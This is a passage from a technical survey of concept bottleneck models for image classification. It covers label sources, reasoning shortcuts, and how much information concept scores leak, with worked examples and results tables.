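Other methods also try to improve the maps of CLIP-based models. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) assigns one prototype to each concept and uses large pretrained models to keep the prototype relevant. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak et al., 2026) separates CLIP's image representation into parts and identifies the pixels that belong to a concept. A better map means a better detector only if covering the region it highlights changes the detector's score.

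*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* goes further and guarantees locality by construction. Its most restricted model computes each concept score from a single small image patch, so the pixels behind each score are known. When trained on the species-level labels, this model still used patches of the head to score concepts about the body, wing and tail. With those labels, a patch of a crow's head predicts "black wing" as well as the wing does, and the head is still visible when the wing is out of the frame.

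## Concepts learned from borrowed, noisy or missing labels

The detectors trained on CUB at least learned from photographs with human concept labels. Most image collections have no such labels, and annotating them is expensive. Designers of newer CBMs therefore borrow labelled images from another dataset, have a pretrained model generate the labels, or train without concept labels. Each of these choices creates another way for spurious cues to influence concept scores.

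### Where the labels come from

A post-hoc CBM can learn its concept vectors from an auxiliary dataset such as Broden, a collection of pictures annotated with colours, textures, objects and parts. The model might learn its vector for "striped" from pictures of fabric and then use it to score plumage. If the striped fabrics were mostly shown in close-up, the vector may partly represent close-ups.

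A label-free CBM labels the task's own images by how well CLIP matches them to each concept name. CLIP encodes the whole image, so an image can score higher for "boat" because of anything that often appears alongside boats. Some concept names have no visual meaning. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) gives "spicy" and "loud" as examples from automatically written lists. An image can match "loud" only through something else it shows, such as a drum kit or a crowd.

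The vision-language-guided CBM (VLG-CBM) takes its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches an image for whatever a text phrase describes. A concept counts as present if the detector draws at least one sufficiently confident box for it. The box should tie the label to a place in the image, but De Santis and colleagues report that the annotation also depends on the image's class, so the labels contain information about the class the model has to predict. For example, if a labeller searches for "webbed feet" only in pictures of species listed as having them, birds of all other species are labelled "absent", whatever their feet look like.

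Another option is to ask a multimodal language model whether a concept is present and use the probability of "yes" as the label. De Santis and colleagues instead extract features from a trained network with a *sparse autoencoder*, which represents the network's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. They then have GPT-4.1 name each feature and label up to 1,000 images for it, in grids of 25. They spread these images across the classes so that a concept's labels do not simply mark one class. Each request also includes, for reference, the 25 images that most activate the feature. If those images share a background, the language model could treat the background as part of the concept.

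### The error from a borrowed dataset

Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse borrowed images and generated labels separately. Both analyses start from their definition of a faithful concept layer g, which minimises the expected concept error on the task itself. A post-hoc CBM trained on Broden minimises the error on Broden's images instead. A result from the theory of domain adaptation limits how much worse the layer can do on the task:

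R_task(g) ≤ R_aux(g) + ½d + Ω + λ.

R_task and R_aux are the average absolute concept errors on the task and auxiliary datasets. The divergence d measures how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. Ω accounts for the limited number of images, and λ is the smallest combined error a single concept layer could achieve on both datasets.

To estimate d, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier on the frozen network's activations to predict which dataset an image came from. If its error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that does no better than chance gives d = 0, and a perfect one gives d = 2. When d = 2, ½d is already 1, the largest possible error for concept scores between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. The estimate is therefore more useful for choosing between auxiliary datasets than for guaranteeing that one is good enough. It also counts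 every visible difference between the datasets, including some that may not affect the concept.

It needs no concept labels for the task's images, which is a great practical advantage. On Elements, a set of artificial images described below, its correlation with the actual increase in error from one dataset to another was above 0.9. For Broden and CUB the correlation was above 0.85, but this is based on only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself.

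In the bird test, Schmalwasser and colleagues took the positive examples from one dataset and the negative examples from the other, to imitate a practitioner who has no labelled examples of a concept in the target data. When the positives come from Broden and the negatives from CUB, anything that distinguishes a Broden picture from a CUB picture also predicts the concept label. A vector for "beak" trained this way could learn the style of Broden's photographs. Some of the measured error may come from this pairing rather than from any difference in how beaks look in the two datasets.

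Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because a concept means the same thing in both datasets. This shared meaning ensures that one correct rule exists for both, but a linear layer on frozen activations may not be able to express it. If the network represents striped fabric and striped wings in unrelated ways, no single vector will identify stripes well in both.

### Random and systematic label errors

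Labelling the task's own images avoids the change of dataset, but the labels may be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that both the number of mistakes and their pattern matter.

Let a(x) be the frozen network's activations, c̃ the generated labels, c the true ones and δ = c̃ − c the label error. The concept layer is linear, with squared error as the loss for unbounded scores or cross-entropy for probabilities. For one image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight from activation j to concept k is then proportional to

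(ĉₖ − cₖ) aⱼ.

Training on the generated labels stops when the average of (ĉₖ − c̃ₖ) aⱼ is zero for every j and k. At that point, the gradient of the loss on the *true* labels is

E[(ĉₖ − cₖ) aⱼ] = E[(ĉₖ − c̃ₖ) aⱼ] + E[(c̃ₖ − cₖ) aⱼ] = E[δₖ aⱼ],

because the first of the two terms is zero. The loss is convex, so if E[δₖ aⱼ] is also zero for every concept and activation, the layer is as good as one trained on the true labels. This happens when the labels are perfect, or when the errors are unrelated to the network's activations.

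In their example of a harmful error, a labeller marks "boat" wherever there is water. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 photographs show water and that 100 of these include a boat. The labeller marks all 300, so δ = 1 on 200 of them. If an activation a is 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise, the average of δ × a is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not change this average. The concept layer learns to raise its score for "boat" when there is water, and only better labels would correct this.

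Now suppose the labeller makes its mistakes at random, missing 20 of the boats and wrongly marking a boat in 20 of the water pictures that have none. The errors on the water activation add up to −20 + 20 = 0.

However, the errors cancel less completely than this suggests. For an activation that responds to hulls, only the missed boats count, and the errors add up to −20. Randomly flipped labels therefore do not strictly meet the condition, because a flip can only lower a label of 1 and raise a label of 0. If a labeller randomly flips a quarter of all labels, the average label is 0.75 where the concept is present and 0.25 where it is absent. A layer that fits these averages gives probabilities that are too close to one half but still on the correct side of it, so random errors can leave the yes-or-no decisions unchanged.

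### The Elements experiment

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both analyses on Elements, where the true concepts are known because a program draws the images. Each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, and a class is a combination of the three, such as "red striped square". There are 36 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 3%. The frozen network was trained on images with several objects, but each task image shows only one.

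They trained concept layers on four sets of correctly labelled images: one of task images, two of images with several objects each, and one of out-of-distribution abstract patterns. They also trained layers on task images with labels from CLIP, DINOv3 (another pretrained image network) and Grounding DINO, and on correct labels with 25% random noise.

They then attached two heads to each layer. The *trained head* learned to predict the class from that layer's scores. The *oracle head* applied the rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes, and did not adapt to the layer.

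| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy on training labels | Concept accuracy on task | Trained head | Oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Out-of-distribution patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |
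| True labels with 25% random noise | 75% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 79% | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 85% | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 74% | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case, so task accuracy did not reveal the bad concepts. A head can learn any consistent relationship between scores and classes, even when the scores are computed from random directions. If red squares always produce the same odd pattern of scores, the head can learn to map that pattern to "red square", whatever the scores are called. The oracle head cannot adjust in this way because it uses the "red" score as a measure of redness. A large accuracy gap between the two heads therefore shows that the trained head relies on scores that do not mean what their names suggest.

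Concept accuracy can mislead too. The layer trained on abstract patterns was 98% accurate on those patterns, so checking it only on that borrowed dataset would have revealed no problem. The layer trained on noisy labels matched only 75% of those labels but 98% of the true ones, so checking it only against its training labels would have made it look much less accurate than it was.

Even accuracy against the true concepts on the task was a poor guide to the oracle head's accuracy. With Grounding DINO's labels, concept accuracy was 85% but the oracle head's accuracy was only 4%. As with the bird attributes, most concepts are absent from any given image, so a layer that rarely predicts a concept is present will usually be right, but the oracle head needs all three attributes to identify the object. In the second row, concept accuracy was only 70% but the oracle head reached 99%, probably because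 the concept vectors pointed in the right directions but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" had shifted. The vectors were nearly parallel to those trained on the task images, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

The Grounding DINO result is close to a worst case, because the detector learned from natural photographs and was tested on geometric shapes on a white background. It struggled with these images, though it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. The result does not imply that VLG-CBMs are this bad on ordinary photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues also checked the first 50 attributes of CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, and all three labelling models made errors that correlated significantly with the network's activations. Some of the measured error may come from CUB's own attribute labels, which contain systematic mistakes.

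They also propose ranking labelling models by the correlation between label errors and activations. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. The oracle head gives the opposite ranking. The gradient argument is sound, but the correlation does not fully capture it. One reason for the reversed ranking may be that a correlation ignores the size of the errors. It also subtracts their average, whereas E[δₖ aⱼ] does not, so it understates the errors of a detector that misses a concept nearly everywhere.

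A practical drawback of the oracle head is that someone has to know the correct rule. In Elements, the rule is part of the program that draws the images. For real photographs, a designer could learn it from images with true concept labels, as in the independent training of Koh and colleagues, or write down which concepts define each class. But people use post-hoc CBMs because they lack concept labels, and anyone who had enough of them could train the detector directly. A small labelled sample might be enough for testing, though not for training.

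A good result with the oracle head would also not prove that the detector uses the right features, because a detector could pass the test by recognising the species and returning its standard attributes.

### Training on class labels alone

If concept labels are missing altogether, a designer can fix the head in advance and hope that the detector learns the concepts the head requires. This is common in *neuro-symbolic* models, which combine a neural concept detector with a head written as a logical rule. A driving model might have the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". It learns from dashcam images labelled "stop" or "go", with no labels for pedestrians or red lights.

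In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) point out that such a model can treat pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. They call this a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the model fits the training labels as well as possible but its concepts differ from the true ones. In their example, someone reuses the detector in an autonomous ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, so the ambulance drives on when pedestrians are in the road.

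The simplest complete example uses exclusive or (XOR). An image shows two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match, and the head applies this rule exactly. Suppose the detector reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True digits | True label | Detected digits | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
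| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets every concept wrong but still predicts every label correctly, because (1 − a) ⊕ (1 − b) = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ stands for XOR. More training images would not help, because the table already covers every possible pair of digits.

The error would show up if a user tried to correct a concept. Suppose the true digits are 0 and 1 and the model reports 1 and 0. If the user changes only the first score to its true value, the head receives 0 and 0 and predicts 0. The predicted label was correct before this change and is now wrong, even though the concepts are more accurate.

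In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), 11 of 20 training runs on images of this kind ended with the digits reversed. A roughly even split is expected, because the correct solution and the shortcut fit the labels equally well.

The model's confidence doesn't reveal a wrong solution either. A well-calibrated model would be undecided between the two solutions, but many neuro-symbolic models predict each concept independently. If such a model gave each digit a 50% chance of being 1, it would also give each label a 50% chance and do badly in training. Training therefore pushes it to become confident in one solution, which may be the wrong one. A model that can represent joint probabilities can instead, for the digits 0 and 1, put half its probability on "0, 1" and half on "1, 0". It then predicts the label with certainty while remaining unsure about the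 digits.

### Conditions that rule the shortcut out

Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let α be a map from the true concepts to the detected ones, and f the fixed head. If the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, the number of shortcuts in which each combination of true concepts always produces the same detected ones is

Σ_α 1{ f(α(c)) = f(c) for every c in the training data } − 1.

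The sum counts the maps that leave every training label correct, and the 1 subtracted at the end is for the correct map.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) counts the possible shortcuts for XOR. A detector that can map any pair of digits to any other has two acceptable outputs for each of the four pairs, since two pairs share each label. That gives 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the model applies the same single-digit detector to both halves of the image, only two maps remain: the correct one and the one that swaps 0 and 1.

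With a shared reader, a single concept label of "1" on an image of a 1 is enough to exclude the reversal, provided that the model also fits this label. Without a shared reader, one label excludes only the maps that get that image wrong, so the designer needs labels for every combination to be sure of excluding the rest.

A second task can also rule out the reversal. Suppose the same detector must predict both whether the digits differ and whether both are 1. A reversed detector reads two 0s as two 1s and gets the second answer wrong. Marconato and colleagues tested this idea with sums and products of digits. Three neuro-symbolic methods had F1 scores for concept quality of about 0 out of 100 when they learned only sums on a small set of digit pairs, but at least 98.3 when they learned sums and products together.

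Penalizing poor reconstruction of the input is less effective. It can stop the detector from merging different digits but not from swapping them, because swapping loses no information. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses this limitation along with those of concept supervision. In XOR with three digits and an unrestricted detector, four combinations share each label, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps fit the labels. Requiring different combinations to stay distinct reduces the number to 4! × 4! = 576, of which 575 are shortcuts.

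Small changes in the task can affect which shortcuts are possible. With three digits and one shared reader, the full reversal no longer works, because reversing three digits changes the label. Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts in all of the well-fitted three-digit models with unrestricted detectors, and in none when they made the model handle each digit separately. Handling digits separately also removed all shortcuts when the task was to add two digits and the training data included every pair. With a shared reader, this happens because the training data pairs each digit with itself. If the reader turns digit d into α(d), a correct sum for that pair requires 2α(d) = 2d, so α(d) must equal d.

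That argument fails if the necessary pairs are missing. When the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the same kind of model scored 85 to 99 on labels but below 1 on concepts. No single remedy worked reliably for all three methods. Two of them needed both concept labels and a penalty that encouraged the model to use all the digits, and the third remained below 62 with every combination of remedies. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such failures to symmetries in the constraints: if two concepts can be swapped without breaking a rule, training cannot determine which is which.

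If the count is zero, a model with a fixed head that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the true concepts, provided it satisfies a condition called *extremality*. This condition requires that the model always loses some confidence in its answer when it divides its probability between concept combinations that lead to different labels. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, a correct rule and a perfect fit, so it is mainly useful for identifying risky tasks before training.

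Marconato and colleagues tested a model on real driving scenes, using a rule that linked 21 concepts to four actions. Trained without concept labels, the model scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. With concept labels, it scored 68.2 and 60.5. The labels helped least with the concepts behind "turn left", because annotators had marked many of them as absent when they were present, and the rule did not make up for these systematic errors.

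### When the model also learns the rule

An ordinary CBM also learns its head, so it can fail in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues extend the analysis to *joint reasoning shortcuts*, in which the concepts, the rule or both differ from the intended ones. They count about 100,000 of these in the small task of predicting whether the sum of two digits, each limited to a few values, is odd or even.

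Their definition of a correct model allows the concepts to be reordered or negated if the head undoes the change, because concepts learned without labels have no names. The reversed XOR detector therefore counts as correct when the head is learned. This is reasonable for unnamed concepts, since an analyst can check them against labelled examples and name them afterwards. But if the designer has already named a score "the digit is 1", reversing it makes every explanation that uses it false.

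In experiments on the odd-or-even task with all ten digits, a CBM without concept labels had an average F1 score of 0.90 for the answer and 0.09 for the concepts (here on a scale from 0 to 1). Giving a neuro-symbolic model the correct rule raised its concept score only to 0.43. Remedies that need no labels, including reconstruction, did not improve concept quality, but one of them, contrastive learning, stopped the model from merging different digits. Contrastive learning trains the model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image.

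Concept labels alone were not enough either, because they specify what the detector should output but not how the head should handle combinations of concepts missing from training. In another version, the training data never included an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit this data by reading each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second from the first. The rule fails on the missing pairs, where the difference is −1. On those pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues' CBM scored 0.01 without supervision and 0.40 with full concept labels. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the head on true concepts paired with the correct answers.

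### Copying a teacher network's shortcut

Some methods avoid concept labels by imitating a network that already performs the task. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pool of unnamed features found by a sparse autoencoder. It trains an ordinary network, the *teacher*, and builds a small CBM by adding the features that best explain the teacher's outputs.

They add one feature per round. If C holds the values of the features chosen so far and Y the teacher's outputs, they first fit Y as a weighted sum of the columns of C and a constant. The residual R is the part of Y that this sum does not explain. They look for new candidates in the areas of the image that matter to the teacher but not yet to the CBM, and give each candidate feature j the score

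sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ contains the feature's values across all images. The candidate with the highest score joins the CBM. On a set of everyday objects, for example, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

The same procedure will select a spurious feature if the teacher relies on one. If a teacher recognises wolves by snow, a CBM without a snow feature will leave much of the teacher's "wolf" output unexplained, and a feature that responds to snow will get a high score. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their final head trains on the true class labels, but if images labelled "wolf" also tend to contain snow, this training does not discourage the head from using the snow feature.

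If the snow feature is named "snow", the explanation can still be faithful. But someone may wrongly take close agreement with the teacher as evidence that the concepts are good reasons. The name could also be wrong, and then the explanation would hide the shortcut.

Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list of concepts should make shortcuts easier for people to find. On five of six image datasets, their CBM used 16 to 60 times fewer features than a linear classifier on the full pool, and reading a few dozen names is more practical than reading thousands. On the sixth, a set of skin lesion images, the model needed 135 features to reach even 90% of its full accuracy, so a doctor checking it for shortcuts would have a much longer list to read. Stammer and colleagues did not test whether people find more shortcuts with a shorter list.

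## Extra information carried by concept scores

Even if a detector learns from accurate labels and uses the right part of the image, its explanations can mislead because of leakage, which is information in the concept scores beyond what the true concept values contain. For example, a wing is either black or not, but the score for that concept is a number with many decimal places, and the label head can use all of them.

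### One concept and four species

Suppose a task has four equally likely species, A, B, C and D, and a single concept, "black wing", which is true of C and D. The detector gives every A a score of 0.1, every B 0.2, every C 0.8 and every D 0.9. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector gets the concept right for every bird. But each species also has its own score, so the head can identify the species from the score.

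Information theory can measure the excess. The *entropy* H(y) measures uncertainty about the label. For four equally likely species it is 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. The *mutual information* I(a; b) measures how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. The score identifies the species, so I(ĉ; y) = 2 bits. The true concept only narrows the choice to two species, so I(c; y) = 1 bit. The excess as a share of the label's entropy is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

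Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the extra information. The head then cannot distinguish between two species, and its best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

Leakage can also make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. Suppose the head picks the species whose usual score for "black wing" is nearest to the bird's score. A user looks at a bird of species C, correctly agrees that its wing is black and raises the score from 0.8 to 1. The answer then changes from C to D, because 1 is nearer to D's usual score.

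### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee x-ray models with one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared each model with a head that received the true value of the same concept. The table gives the error (RMSE) in the predicted grade for three of the concepts and for all ten together.

| Concepts | Joint | Sequential | Independent | Head given true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
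| Concept 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Concept 6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Concept 10 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, predicting from the true value gives an error of 0.80, but the jointly trained model has an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten concepts. The choice of concept hardly affected the joint model's error, which stayed between 0.44 and 0.50, while errors from the true values ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. A single score can represent a severity grade because the grade lies on one scale, and the label loss seems to have turned each score into an estimate of the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues do not report how well these scores still predicted their own concepts, so some scores may have stopped measuring them.

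One proposed explanation is joint training, since a detector that never trains on the grade isn't rewarded for encoding it. But for concepts 1 and 6, the sequential and independent models also do better than the true concept.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a detector's scores can carry information about a label the detector was not trained on. They took handwritten digits from MNIST, left out every 4 and 5, and trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so their true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A head trained to predict odd or even from the detector's scores was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

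This works because some digits look more like a 4 than others. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction of variation among the images, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Scores for meaningless concepts also leak information. For images of 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as lying on one side of a cut. With 100 such concepts, a head that used the detector's scores distinguished odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for one that used the true yes-or-no values. The 78.3% result shows that a long enough list of irrelevant concepts can predict a label even without leakage.

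The size of the effect also depends on details unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task where the true concepts supported 74.5% accuracy, a detector with unbounded scores gave 95.9%. Accuracy fell to 89.5% when a final function squeezed the scores between 0 and 1.

Leakage grows when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. In another of their experiments, an input depends on three independent numbers, and the label is "yes" if at least two are positive. A designer supplies only two of the three concepts, "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". If they agree, the label is certain. If they disagree, it depends on the third number, so no head using the true values can exceed 75%. Jointly trained models with just these two concepts exceeded 90% when the concept loss had a low weight. Each score also partly predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC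 is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 means no information.)

### Measuring the excess

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, generalise the calculation for the four species. *Concept-task leakage* (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

*Inter-concept leakage* (ICL) measures how much more two scores share than the true concepts do:

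ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

A model's overall figures are averages over its concepts and over pairs of concepts. Some correlation between scores is legitimate, since black wings and black backs go together, and the subtraction accounts for this.

These measures can detect differences that accuracy misses. On an artificial image dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two jointly trained CBMs that differed only in the weight λ on the concept loss. Both had perfect concept and task accuracy. When they replaced all the scores with true concept values, the model with the higher weight lost no task accuracy, while the other lost 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the model with the lower weight.

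CTL has a blind spot, however. The rules of mutual information give

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ).

The first term on the right is the information the score adds about the label once the true concept is known. The second is the information the true concept adds about the label once the score is known. CTL therefore subtracts the information the detector lost from the information it leaked. Suppose the "black wing" detector gives one score to species A and C and another to B and D. The score is then unrelated to black wings, but it contains 1 bit about the label, just as the true concept does, so CTL is zero. Parisini and colleagues treat a negative CTL as a sign of poor concept learning, but a poor detector can also have a CTL of zero, so CTL needs to be read together with concept accuracy.

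Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring the first term directly, for all concepts at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

In the example, this gives the full 1 bit. But because it takes all the true concepts as known, it doesn't count information in one score about another listed concept. CTL does count such information if it helps predict the label.

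All of these quantities must be estimated from a finite sample. Makonnen and colleagues trained one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together, then used the difference between their losses as the estimate. Each loss tends to overstate the entropy it estimates, so the difference can be too high or too low. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 controlled levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the leakage did, but in the smallest setting some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. Of the three kinds of classifier they tried, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gave the steadiest results.

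Parisini and colleagues instead use a nearest-neighbour estimator, which uses the distances between data points to estimate how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Its bias changes with the number of dimensions. This matters little for single scores, but it rules out comparing a CEM's vectors with true yes-or-no concepts. For CEMs they therefore report how much information the vectors contain about the label, without subtracting a baseline. ICL has another problem, because the entropy of a continuous score depends on its scale and can be negative, so dividing by it does not give a proper percentage.

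Parisini and colleagues validated the measures by checking whether models with more leakage lost more accuracy under full intervention, compared with a head trained on the true concepts. The correlation with CTL was between 0.49 and 0.84 on eight datasets (0.72 on CUB), and an older measure did worse on all of them. On models with rounded scores and independently trained heads, which they treat as free of leakage, both measures were close to zero. This is good evidence that CTL tracks something real, but accuracy loss under intervention is an incomplete benchmark. In the example of the four species, the head is right 50% of the time when it receives true values, and so is the best head trained on them. The loss is therefore zero, although CTL is 0.5. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that although poor results under intervention prove leakage, good results do not rule it out.

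### What different designs leak

Parisini and colleagues find more leakage when the concept loss has a low weight, the scores are unbounded rather than probabilities, the concept list is incomplete, or the head is too simple for the task. Raising the weight on the concept loss reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. A linear head, which designers often choose because people can read its weights, can increase leakage. If the label depends on a combination of concepts that a weighted sum cannot express, the detector can compute the combination and store the result in the scores.

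In CEMs, task accuracy rises with how much information the concept vectors contain about the label, and is unrelated to concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90% of CUB's concepts barely changed a CEM's task accuracy.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard training objective trains each score to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from also encoding the rest of the image. In their *minimal CBM*, each score is meant to contain all the information about its concept and nothing else.

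Their method gives each binary concept two fixed targets, 3 for present and −3 for absent, and penalises the squared distance between the score and its target. Adding random noise to the scores helps hide small remaining differences. In the four-species example, the penalty would pull the scores of C and D towards the same value, so the head could no longer distinguish C from D.

They then measured how much information the internal scores of several designs carry about features missing from the concept list. Each leakage figure below is the share of a feature's entropy that the scores account for beyond what the listed concepts already do. In Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes, the task is to name an object's shape, and the unlisted features are wall colour, floor colour and orientation. For CUB, they supplied twelve groups of attributes and withheld the other fifteen.

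| Model | Shapes3D: colours | Shapes3D: orientation | Shapes3D: task accuracy | CUB: withheld attributes | CUB: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| CEM | 15.8% | 40.9% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 0.2% | 0.0% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
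| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3D, the listed concepts barely help predict the shape. Two designs whose heads receive only binary concept values scored 29.7%, little better than guessing among four shapes. The ordinary CBM had perfect concept accuracy and classified every shape correctly, so nearly all of its success came from leakage.

The minimal CBM with a weak penalty also identified every shape correctly, although its scores carried almost no information about the colours or orientation. The scores must still have contained information about the shape, which this test did not measure. Low leakage of a few chosen features therefore does not imply low leakage overall. On the bird photographs, even the strong penalty removed only about a third of the measured leakage, and it lowered task accuracy by four points.

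### Rounding, side channels and a leakage penalty

Rounding is the simplest remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data whose concepts give no information about the label. Heads given soft scores reached high accuracy, while heads given rounded scores fell to about 50%. Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, so the method runs the detector many times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the rounded scores. This average is graded again and could in principle leak extra information, but accuracy on the uninformative data stayed near 50%.

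Even a rounded score can leak extra information through its errors. If a detector wrongly reports black wings mostly for one species, a head trained on its outputs can learn to recognise that species from the mistake. A head trained only on true concept values cannot learn this.

Another idea is to carry the missing information in a *side channel*, a set of unnamed values that goes to the head alongside the concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this in the task with three numbers, adding one unnamed value that could represent the missing concept. It did not reliably do so, and the two named scores still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of almost 0.7, so adding a side channel does not by itself keep extra information out of the named scores.

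Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage while training their model, f-CBM, by adding the square of the difference in the CTL formula to the loss. They use a smooth estimate of mutual information so that training can reduce this term. Because the difference is squared, the loss also penalises a score that contains less information about the label than the true concept does. The penalty starts at zero and grows so that it doesn't interfere while the detector is still learning its concepts.

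One concept in their news model was "athletic performance". Early in training, its scores separated technology, music and food articles from one another, although there is no reason to expect these classes to differ in athletic performance. Later in training, the scores for the three classes largely overlapped. On average across otherwise matching versions of the model, the penalty lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while task accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

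A model trained to lower a measure may do well on that measure without improving in other ways, so interventions are a useful separate check. On the news data, f-CBM was the only one of four designs whose accuracy kept rising as Moreau and colleagues inserted true concept values. However, on 15 bird species with the larger of two underlying networks, f-CBM leaked more than independent training (CTL of 0.045 versus 0.025), though its task accuracy was higher (85.3% versus 72.3%).

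The "true" values in the news experiment came from pretrained networks that rated how well each concept's name matched the article and its picture. CTL measures the excess over these values, so it does not count a spurious cue already present in them.

### Whether some leakage is benign

Most of this work treats leakage as a defect, but *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate it would make concept-based models impractical. Nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. When the list is incomplete, the image contains information about the label that the true concepts lack, I(Y; X | C) > 0, and a model that uses none of this information will be less accurate.

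He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a remainder Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders together to hold everything about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

*Localisation* requires whatever concept i adds about the label to sit in the part that an intervention changes:

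I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −i means all the other concepts. A user can then correct "black wing" without disturbing the unnamed information, and the head will respond to the correction.

To encourage this, he adds a second label loss, which he computes after replacing every concept with its true value. He proves that minimising this loss maximises the information in the remainders if interventions are already localised. Because the proof assumes localisation, he justifies it separately with the hypothesis that training favours simple solutions, and that using the concept value where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

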